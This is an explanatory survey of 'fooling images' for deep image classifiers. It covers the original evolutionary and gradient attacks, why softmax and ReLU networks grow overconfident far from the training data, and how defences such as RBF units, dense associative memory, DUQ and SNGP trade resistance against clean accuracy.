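# Can deep neural networks be designed to resist fooling images without losing accuracy?

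## Fooling images and what it means to resist them

A fooling image is an input that an image classifier assigns to one of its learned classes with high confidence, although no person would place it in any of them. It may look like television static or wallpaper, yet the network may label it "robin" with over 99% confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) named these images and described three ways to make them. The paper studied deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of learned weights. It mainly used AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers have since proposed many designs to prevent fooling. Whether any of them works, and whether it preserves accuracy on ordinary photographs, depends a good deal on what "prevent" means.

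### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

The probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves its output unchanged. It therefore discards any sign that the evidence is weak for all classes. The exponential in softmax then magnifies the differences. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blamed the exponential for many overconfident predictions, since a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a lot. If 999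 of 1,000 logits are equal and the last one is higher, a gap of 7 gives a confidence of 52%, a gap of 10 gives 96%, and a gap of 14 gives 99.9%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise, which had not been optimised in any way, to a small network trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, its average confidence was 91%.

The list of classes is also closed. The probabilities have to sum to 1 over the known classes, which leaves no room for "none of these". Bendale (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, traced fooling to this forced choice and argued that a recognition system needs rejection, the option of assigning an input to no known class. The forced choice clearly explains why the network names a class, but less clearly why it does so with high confidence. Softmax allows a network to give each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1%, which would show that it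 favours none of them. Ordinary training doesn't teach the network to do this, because every training image has a correct class and training pushes that class's probability towards 1. A designer can therefore either add a way to reject inputs or teach the network to flatten its probabilities when an input fits no known class.

### Neighbouring problems

Adversarial examples, a better-known failure than fooling images, are recognisable inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. For example, changes too small to see can make a network classify a photograph of a lion as a library. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that the term has no precise definition, but that most researchers require the altered image to be close to a real one under some numerical measure of distance. Fooling images, by contrast,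 are far from all the training data by any reasonable measure, whether of pixels or of appearance.

The difference affects what a defender can do, because the altered lion still has a right answer and a developer can add it to the training set under "lion". A fooling image has no such answer, but a developer can invent a label for it, such as an extra class for fooling images or a target of equal probabilities. Several defences do this, so Lai and Jin (2025) go too far when they argue, in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, that fooling images have no coherent label and so cannot be used in conventional supervised training at all. However, nothing guarantees that what the network learns from an invented label will apply to the next batch of strange images.

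Outliers, or out-of-distribution inputs, come from outside the distribution that the network learned to classify. For a digit classifier, a typeface letter and a photograph of a church are both outliers. Every fooling image is an outlier, but the typical outlier was not produced by searching for a high score from the network. Tests on ordinary outliers measure how often a network errs on images chosen in advance, whereas an attack searches for any image that causes an error.

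### The three original attacks

Two of the attacks use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the versions that score better. The attacker needs only the network's output probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found at each point of a chosen space of features (*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, 2015). Here the points are the classes, so the algorithm stores one image per class. At each step it picks a stored image at random and mutates it. If the network gives the new image a higher score for any class than it gave that class's stored image, the new image replaces the stored one, even if its parent came from a different class.

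The two attacks mutate different things. The raw-pixel attack mutates the three colour values of each pixel in a 256 × 256 image. These values start as uniform random noise, and each initially has a 10% chance of mutating, which halves every 1,000 generations. Against LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, the attack took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, static that the network classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. The attack was less successful on ImageNet, where the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it did find images that scored 99% or more for 45 classes.

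The other evolutionary attack evolves images indirectly, through compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN is a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Evolution changes its wiring, its weights and the functions at its nodes, and those functions produce regular patterns. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a Gaussian makes the left half of the image mirror the right, and passing the vertical one through a sine makes bands that repeat from top to bottom. With this encoding, the median confidence on ImageNet reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, a quarter of the number used for raw pixels.

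Nguyen and colleagues had reasonably hoped for recognisable pictures, since visitors to the website PicBreeder, choosing by eye, had bred CPPN images that both people and AlexNet could identify. When the network did the choosing, evolution produced features that set one class apart from the others and left out the rest of the object. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat such a feature, and deleting the extra copies often lowered the confidence a little. Dog and cat classes were the hardest to fool. Perhaps AlexNet overfitted less on them because its training set contained so many dogs, or perhaps an image that scores high for a Japanese spaniel also scores for a Blenheim spaniel and softmax splits the probability between them. The experiments do not separate the two explanations, and both may be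 true.

Gradient ascent, the remaining attack, needs access to the network's weights. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen class, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus a trace of noise and reached 99.99% confidence on images that were still mostly unrecognisable. When they added a penalty that shrinks the pixel values slightly at every step, the images looked more like the target classes and the average confidence fell to 98.6%.

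For comparison with real photographs, Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set (*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*). Its median confidence was 60.3% overall, 33.7% on the photographs it got wrong and 86.7% on those it got right. The median for the CPPN images, 88.11%, is slightly higher than for the correctly classified photographs, so ignoring answers below some confidence threshold would not solve the problem. At a threshold of 88%, champions for more than half of the classes would still pass, while more than half of the correctly classified photographs would fail. Because AlexNet classifies 57.4% of the photographs correctly, under 29% of them would be both correctly classified and accepted.

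### The low raw-pixel score was a matter of budget

A large dataset does not protect a network against static, despite the 21.59% for raw pixels. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, reran both evolutionary attacks on AlexNet and on two later classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They first used the original budgets, 8,000 queries to the network per class for raw pixels and 2,000 for CPPNs, and then allowed 50,000 for each. They also added a simple attack of their own, SPOOF, which starts from a black canvas and repeatedly sets one colour channel of one random pixel to a random value, keeping the change if the target class's probability rises.

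| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, original budget | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Raw pixels, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| CPPN, original budget | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The percentages are median confidences across the 1,000 classes. On AlexNet, the raw-pixel attack rose from about 25% to nearly 100% when essentially the same method was given about six times as many queries. ResNet-50 looks more resistant than the others except in the last row, where a cruder search with the same number of queries reaches 98%. SPOOF's images are almost empty, with a median of between 1.25% and 3.62% of the canvas changed. The medians somewhat overstate SPOOF's success. Its mean confidence was 75% on AlexNet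 and 80% on ResNet-50, so a fair number of classes resisted the attack, though the mean on ViT-B/16 was 99%.

### Are the images really unrecognisable?

The definition of a fooling image depends on what people would say it shows, and psychologists have disputed what they would say. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 200 people 48 of the CPPN images, each with AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that when people chose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the network on about 10% of images, against 2% by chance. A few images that resembled their labels, such as a "chain-link fence", accounted for much of this agreement. When the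 three alternative labels shared the image's obvious features, such as other things with a bright orange curve for a supposed volcano, agreement was 28.5%, against 25% by chance. Agreement was at chance for images of static that Dujmović and colleagues made by following gradients.

In all of these experiments, people had to choose from a given set of labels, as a softmax does, and could not answer "none of these". The results show that some evolved images contain hints of their class, as Nguyen and colleagues had already said, but not that anyone would call the orange curve a volcano unprompted. A handful of the original images probably should not count as fooling images, but this objection does not apply to the images that look like static.

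### Transfer and ensembles

Comparing a network's labels with those of a second network could expose fooling images that work only on the first. Nguyen and colleagues tested how often such images fool both, using pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On ImageNet, 64.4% of the CPPN images evolved against one network got the same label from the other, but only 6.1% got it from both with a confidence of 99% or more. For the digit networks, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. The overlap was smaller between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, a deeper network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. However, Dujmović and colleagues collected 20 fooling images to which at least nine out of ten different ImageNet networks confidently gave the same label.

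So checking images with a second network would catch most of those that an attacker made for the first network alone, but an attacker who knows about the second network can target both. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet) and evolved images to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, they had images with an average confidence of 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes, which requires at least 70% from each network. The median over all classes was 65.2%. The ensemble made fooling harder, but 231 vulnerable classes are still too many for a defender to accept. The search was also short compared with the 2025 rerun, so 231 should be treated as a minimum.

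### Three strengths of claim

The ensemble does well on old fooling images but badly when one searches for new ones. Papers on defences often conflate these two tests, so it helps to give the possible claims separate names.

A *fixed-set claim* is that a network has low confidence on a particular collection of images, assembled in advance. Such a claim is easy to test and easy to satisfy. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested a detection score on 10,000 images of uniform noise and 10,000 of Gaussian noise. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the score accepted 95% of the real photographs and 0.0% of either kind of noise. This result covers only noise taken directly from a random number generator. The raw-pixel attack starts from similar noise but then changes it, and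 the test did not cover the images it might produce.

A *search claim* is that confidence stays low on every image that a stated search can find. The claim has to specify the starting point, the attacker's access and the number of queries, since the AlexNet figures above show how much the number of queries alone can change the result. It should also name an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence and aimed at all its parts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data. The attack comes after the defence is complete, and if the defender then changes something, the attacker can attack again. Adaptive evaluations are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading machine-learning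 conferences, although the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have sufficed for all thirteen. Those defences concerned adversarial examples, where the attacker must stay close to a given photograph. Someone making fooling images can search the rest of image space too, so there is little reason to expect defences against them to do better.

A *universal claim* is that confidence is low on every unrecognisable image. No search can establish this, because even greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, have about 10^1,888 possibilities. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a network's output stays within a bound for every input in a stated set. It could establish the claim in principle, but the set has to be specified, and "unrecognisable" has no formula. Proofs therefore cover a stand-in, such as all images within a fixed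 distance of a given noise image, and the reader has to judge how much of the real problem it captures. The universal claim is also trivially true of a useless network that gives every class the same probability for every input, so any claim of resistance needs to be reported with an accuracy figure.

### Measuring accuracy and resistance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly, whatever its confidence. This makes it a poor measure of how much a defence harms performance. A defence could lower confidence on photographs and fooling images alike without changing clean accuracy, and then any confidence threshold that rejected the fooling images would reject the photographs too. Thresholded accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with confidence above a set threshold, would reveal this loss. *Reducing Network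 Agnostophobia* (2018) calls this measure the correct classification rate and plots it against the share of outliers whose confidence exceeds the same threshold. At the lowest threshold, thresholded accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy belongs to the study of adversarial examples. It is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the worst perturbation of bounded size. The bound defines a perturbation ball, all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original x, where the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel. Nobody can check the whole ball by trial, so researchers approximate the worst case with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

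x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

Here L is the network's loss on the correct class, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π moves the image back to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step takes it outside. Without Π, and with the probability of a chosen class in place of the loss, this procedure is close to the gradient ascent that produced fooling images in 2014. However, the balls in a robust-accuracy test surround recognisable images, so a high score gives no direct information about images far from all of them.

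The usual measures for outlier detection test how well a detector separates outliers from real inputs, meaning those from the known distribution. The detector gives each input a score, often the network's confidence, and accepts inputs that score above some threshold. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold admits 95% of real inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real input scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Both measures remain standard, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), for example, uses them.

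Neither metric was designed for fooling images. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the confidence values are absurd. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 97%, although the average confidence on the noise was 77%. AUROC also averages over the outliers in the test. With 10,000 outliers, one that scores higher than every real photograph lowers the AUROC by only a hundredth of a percentage point, yet an attacker needs only one such image. The false-positive rate has the same weakness, and it is measured at a threshold that rejects one real input in twenty. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) explains that no threshold gives a low false-positive rate when many probabilities equal 1 to any reasonable precision. This matters for fooling images because the attacks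 push scores toward 1.

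## Why confidence grows far from the training data, and units that stop it

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that fooling images are everywhere, even though the evolutionary attacks took thousands of queries per class to find them. It attributed this to most networks behaving too much like linear functions, whose outputs are most extreme far from the data.

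### The linear explanation

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n. If every value changes by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the logit rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. This rise can be large even when each change is too small to see, because an image has so many values. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, the logit rises by about 14. If 1,000 classes start with equal logits and the other 999 logits do not change, the classifier's confidence in this class rises from 0.1% to 99.9%.

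Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this mainly to explain adversarial examples, but ε can be much larger for a fooling image. Changing every pixel from mid-grey to black or white, depending on the sign of its weight, raises the same sum by about 983.

Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. The most common part is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several weighted sums. Even networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) units usually operate in the nearly straight middle of the S.

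Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on fooling images by feeding classifiers Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Training data | Noise inputs above 50% | Average confidence on these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
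| Maxout network with separate sigmoid outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax regression has no hidden layers, so depth isn't necessary for the failure, although the deep network did worse. With separate sigmoid outputs, the network scores each digit independently and can reject all ten, yet it still erred on 68% of the noise. The forced choice among known classes, which Bendale blamed for fooling, therefore explains only part of the problem.

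A weakness of the test is that its noise inputs are not valid images if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as elsewhere in the paper. About half of the noise values are then negative, and another 16% are above 1. A typical sample lies about 28 units from the all-black image, as far as the all-white image, which is the most distant valid one. The experiment shows what happens far from the data, but applying the result to real pixel ranges requires a separate argument.

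Most of the errors fell into a few classes. The maxout network called 45.3% of its misclassified noise "5" and none of it "8", while the CIFAR-10 network called about half "frog" and none "airplane". To reach a chosen class i, Goodfellow and colleagues drew a noise sample x and took one step along the gradient of that class's probability:

x + ε ∇ₓ p(y = i | x)

If the network's confidence fell short of 50%, Goodfellow and colleagues drew a new sample and tried again. On CIFAR-10, a single attempt succeeded every time for frogs and trucks and 75.3% of the time on average. The rate for airplanes was 24.7%, or about four attempts per success. They concluded that the evolutionary algorithms were overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the regular patterns in the CPPN images came from the encoding. This seems right for CIFAR-10, where training on Gaussian noise stopped errors on noise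 but not on noise altered by a gradient step. It is less convincing for ImageNet because, as they acknowledged, a step towards one class is more likely to raise another by accident when there are more classes. The 2025 rerun also showed that long searches do help on ImageNet, and the 50% threshold is much lower than the 99% confidence that the original attacks often reached.

### The theorem on ReLU networks

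Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the argument into a theorem. It covers networks built from ReLUs (or the "leaky" variant), with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and average or max pooling. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are f(x) = Vx + a for some fixed matrix V and vector a. The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows. Then, for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a scale α > 0 and a class k such that

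p_k(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and the probability of that class tends to 1 as α grows.

As α grows, the point αx moves away from the origin along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and come back. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Because the rows differ, one class has the largest v_k · x for all but a negligible set of inputs. The gap between its logit and any other is a constant plus a positive multiple of α, so the gap grows without limit and the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

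The effect is easiest to see when all the biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums, are zero. Multiplying the input by any positive α then multiplies every logit by α. With two classes and a logit gap of 1, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Scaling the input tenfold raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to over 99.99%. With ten classes, where the top logit starts 1 above nine tied logits, the same scaling raises the confidence from 23% to 99.96%.

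Dividing the logits by a constant, called a temperature, before the softmax doesn't stop confidence from growing far from the training data, because the gap between the logits grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, as it did for the CPPN images. Hein and colleagues knew of no way to train a network so that the assumption about V fails. It fails in a region only if two classes' logits differ by a fixed amount throughout that region.

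The theorem guarantees high confidence for some class, but not necessarily one the attacker chooses. It also doesn't cover transformers, which are not piecewise affine. In the 2025 rerun, ViT-B/16, a transformer, was the easiest of the three networks to fool with static on the original budget, so the growth of confidence along rays cannot be the whole explanation.

### What bounded pixels change

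The theorem does not cover valid images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and multiplying an image by a large α soon takes it outside that range. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a ReLU network could give low confidence to every unrecognisable image within the range. If it did apply there, any defence would have to use a different kind of network.

Hein and colleagues tested how much protection the bounds give in practice. For each of 10,000 images of uniform noise, they found the smallest α of at least 1 at which an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). They then moved every out-of-range value back to the nearest limit. The networks still gave over 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images,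 depending on the dataset.

These images are valid, but most of them no longer look much like noise. At the median scale for SVHN, about 96% of the values are 1, so the picture is almost white with a few dark or coloured specks. For MNIST, only a third of the values reach the limit. The bounds remove the guarantee that a fooling image exists in almost every direction, but ordinary training still leaves networks open to such images. Training on worst-case noise, as Hein and colleagues proposed, made them much rarer on most datasets, though scaling inputs far enough beyond the pixel range still produced 99.9% confidence.

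### Class signals that need no object

A network can also be overconfident because it has learned that a few scattered pixels are enough to identify a class. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing recognisable. They made their images by deleting nearly everything from real photographs, rather than building them from noise.

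On CIFAR-10, researchers repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its chosen class, until only 5% of the pixels remained, or about 51 of 1,024. Networks trained on whole photographs classified these remnants almost as accurately as the originals. ResNet20 scored 92.5% on both, and ResNet18 scored 94.8% on the remnants and 95.2% on the photographs. Average confidence rose slightly. Four people classified 19.2% of a sample of the remnants correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and people score roughly 94% on the full images.

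Carter and colleagues concluded that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, which any network trained for accuracy may learn. When they trained new networks on nothing but remnants, a ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy on the remnants of unseen test photographs, compared with 51.3% for training and testing on randomly chosen 5% subsets of pixels. There is also some evidence that choosing the pixels, much like the 2014 attacks, is a search for quirks of one network. When a ResNet18 chose the pixels, a second one that differed only in its random starting weights classified just 25.8% of the remnants correctly.

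That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. Which pixels survive depends on the first network's prediction, so a new network might learn the class from their positions alone. The random subsets don't control for this, because their positions carry no information about the class. It is still striking that 51 randomly chosen pixels give five times the accuracy of guessing.

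Results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception v3 network trained on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, against about 77.5% for the standard version on full images. Carter and colleagues found that many of the pixels the standard network needed for 90% confidence lay along the borders of the photograph. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

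Carter and colleagues found that two methods, averaging five networks and input dropout, somewhat increased the number of pixels a network needed to stay confident. Averaging also raised ResNet18's clean accuracy to 96.1%. Input dropout, which randomly blanks a fifth of the pixels in training and testing, lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs by about 5 or 6 points. Neither method eliminated overinterpretation, and an adversarially trained network also showed it. The problem matters for any defence based on distance from the data, because an image with the right 51 pixels may count as near the data if those pixels dominate the network's measure of distance.

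### Units that respond only near stored points

A linear unit responds to every input on one side of a boundary, and its response grows with the input's distance from that boundary. An RBF unit stores a centre c and outputs exp(−γ‖x − c‖²), which equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction, at a rate set by γ. Far from all the centres, every RBF unit outputs nearly 0, so there is almost no evidence for any class.

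Hein and colleagues proved how far is far enough. Take a network that puts one RBF unit on each training point x_l, computes each of its K logits as

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

and passes them through softmax. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let α be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. If

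r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( α / log(1 + Kε) )

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. The proof is short. No two logits can differ by more than α·exp(−γr²), and the condition keeps this below log(1 + Kε), which is too small to move any probability by more than ε.

For 10 classes, ε = 0.01, α = 10 and γ = 1, the inner logarithm is log(1.1) ≈ 0.0953. Dividing α by it gives about 104.9, whose logarithm is about 4.65. The square root of that is about 2.16, so when an input is at least that far from every training image, the network gives no class more than 11% confidence.

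A distance of 2.16 is small, which limits this property's value to a defender. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.08 is enough to cover it, so at this setting the network would be unsure about a digit on a slightly grey background. Lowering γ to 0.01 makes the units more tolerant and increases the required distance to about 21.6. No two 28 × 28 images are more than 28 apart, so the theorem then does not cover much of the image space. Because the guarantee depends on pixel distance, it can also miss unrecognisable images that lie closer than either limit.

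The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested shows the same trade-off. Its confidence never exceeded 50% on noise inputs. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, well below the 10% minimum for the top class in a ten-class softmax. But its average confidence on unaltered test digits was only 60.6%, so a threshold strict enough for safety would reject many of them. RBF units don't tolerate shifts or other ordinary variations, since a digit moved a few pixels can lie far from its stored template.

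Stacking RBF units in layers might have provided that tolerance, but Goodfellow and colleagues couldn't train such networks. Every model that suppressed distant inputs enough to resist adversarial perturbations had a high error even on its training data. One reason is that an RBF unit's output is almost flat far from its centre. Its slope is about 10⁻¹⁰ at a distance of 5 when γ = 1, so training gets almost no signal about how to adjust the unit. The centres are also unstable because the features they are supposed to represent keep changing as the earlier layers learn.

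### Dense associative memory

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, built a network whose units respond to whole prototypes without using distances. Their network for MNIST has 2,000 memories, each a learned pattern the size of an image. It multiplies the image by each memory pixel by pixel and adds up the products to get a match score. It then sets negative scores to zero and raises the rest to a power n. The results determine which class outputs switch on.

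The power n controls how much the best match dominates. A memory whose match is 10% stronger than another's counts 1.2 times as much when n = 2, but 17 times as much when n = 30. At low powers, where the model behaves like an ordinary ReLU network, many memories contribute and each learns a fragment that several digits share. At high powers, most memories come to resemble a complete digit.

Krotov and Hopfield then searched for fooling images by starting from faint Gaussian noise and following the gradient towards each class until the image stopped changing. This produced speckle with n = 2 or 3, but digits that a person can read with n = 20 or 30. In a second test, they showed each network the images made against the others. The n = 2 network gave its own speckle an average confidence of 98.5%, while the n = 20 and n = 30 networks gave it about 10%, the lowest possible for ten classes.

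Clean accuracy barely changed. Test error was 1.51% for n = 2, 1.44% for n = 3, 1.61% for n = 20 and 1.80% for n = 30, compared with about 1.6% for standard networks without convolutions. Krotov and Hopfield also suggested using a high-power network to screen inputs for a more accurate one, so that the screening network's own errors would matter less.

For its time this was unusually direct evidence, because the search targeted the defended network itself and ended in recognisable images. But it was only one kind of search from one kind of starting point, and it relied on gradients, which can become very small when a function contains a 30th power. A search that uses only output scores, as the evolutionary attacks do, might work better. The design also has no equivalent of the RBF theorem. A match grows when the image is scaled up, so the network's outputs can saturate far outside the pixel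 range. The experiments used only MNIST and fully connected networks. Simply replacing the ReLUs in an ordinary network with higher powers helped less, and Krotov and Hopfield couldn't yet say why.

### DUQ and feature collapse

Photographs vary too much for stored templates in pixel space, so later designs measure distance after a deep network has turned the image into a list of features. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, called their version deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ. It replaces the softmax layer with one centroid e_c per class and computes

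K_c = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

Here f(x) is the feature vector, W_c is a learned matrix for the class, n is the number of entries in the centroid, and σ sets how far the response extends. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its confidence. The K_c values don't have to sum to 1, so all of them can be near zero.

Two changes made this trainable where earlier RBF networks had failed. Each centroid is a slowly moving average of the features of its class, which keeps it stable. The loss takes the logarithm of K_c for the correct class, which undoes the exponential and leaves a squared distance, so the training signal no longer vanishes for distant features.

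However, measuring distances in feature space creates a new weakness. Training for accuracy rewards a network for discarding whatever doesn't help tell the classes apart, and an outlier may differ from the training data only in what the network discards. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. In their toy example, two numbers x₁ and x₂ usually lie within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) is far from the data, but it has the same features as (1, 0), so an RBF layer using those features will be fully confident. Similarly, a fooling image can be far from every photograph in pixel space and still have features close to a centroid.

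To counter this, DUQ adds a training penalty that pushes the gradient of the summed K_c with respect to the pixels towards a length of 1. A network whose output must keep changing as the input changes should be less likely to map different inputs to the same features. With CIFAR-10 as the real data and SVHN as the outliers, the penalty raised AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%. An ordinary softmax network, the design DUQ was meant to improve, scored 90.6%, so DUQ beat it only with the penalty.

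van Amersfoort and colleagues admitted that they couldn't fully explain this success. The gradient points in a single direction, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The penalty ensures that the output changes along that one direction and leaves it free to stay flat along the other 3,071, so collapse remains mathematically possible. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%, presumably because it makes the network track differences that are irrelevant to the class.

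DUQ also scales poorly. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports that training it with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet produced no usable model until the penalty, the suspected cause, was removed.

The 2022 paper replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. DUQ then trained and gave better results, though it was still less stable than its rivals. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaced DUQ's feature extractor with a network that can neither shrink nor stretch distances beyond fixed bounds. These bounds make complete collapse in the extractor impossible, rather than just discouraging it during training.

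### SNGP

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) also combines a distance-based output with a restriction on the earlier layers. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, which gives each logit a mean and a variance. With an RBF kernel, as the features move away from the training data, the variance rises towards a maximum and the mean returns to zero, where all classes score equally. The network averages the softmax over the likely values of the logits, so a larger variance spreads the prediction more evenly across the classes.

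An exact Gaussian process would be too slow, so SNGP approximates it with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features. Cosines don't fade with distance, so the return to a tie between the classes is also only approximate.

The earlier layers of SNGP are residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If no correction can stretch distances by more than a factor α < 1, then after B blocks the distance between two inputs is between (1 − α)^B and (1 + α)^B times its original value. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit by shrinking any weight matrix that stretches its input too much. Liu and colleagues preferred it to DUQ's penalty, which can push the corrections in a residual network towards zero, so that some blocks do nothing.

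In a two-dimensional test, the Gaussian process layer alone remained confident far from the data, and adding spectral normalisation fixed this. But the formal guarantee is weak for deep networks. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, two inputs could end up 4,096 times closer together without violating the bound. The limit on the weight matrices is also adjustable, and the proof does not cover settings above 1.

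A deeper difficulty with preserving distances is that two photographs of dogs can be very far apart in pixels, and a classifier has to bring them together. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together make a network preserve differences in meaning instead of differences in pixels, but the proof doesn't show this, because it holds for any distance measured at the input, and spectral normalisation works with pixel values. Any rule loose enough to let a classifier group such photographs together may also let some unrecognisable images through.

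The cost in clean accuracy is small for all three designs:

| Design | Data and network | Ordinary network | With the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense associative memory, n = 30 | MNIST, fully connected | about 98.4% | 98.2% |
| DUQ with penalty | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| DUQ with penalty | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| DUQ with penalty | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 79.8% | 78.5% |
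| SNGP | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 79.8% | 79.9% |

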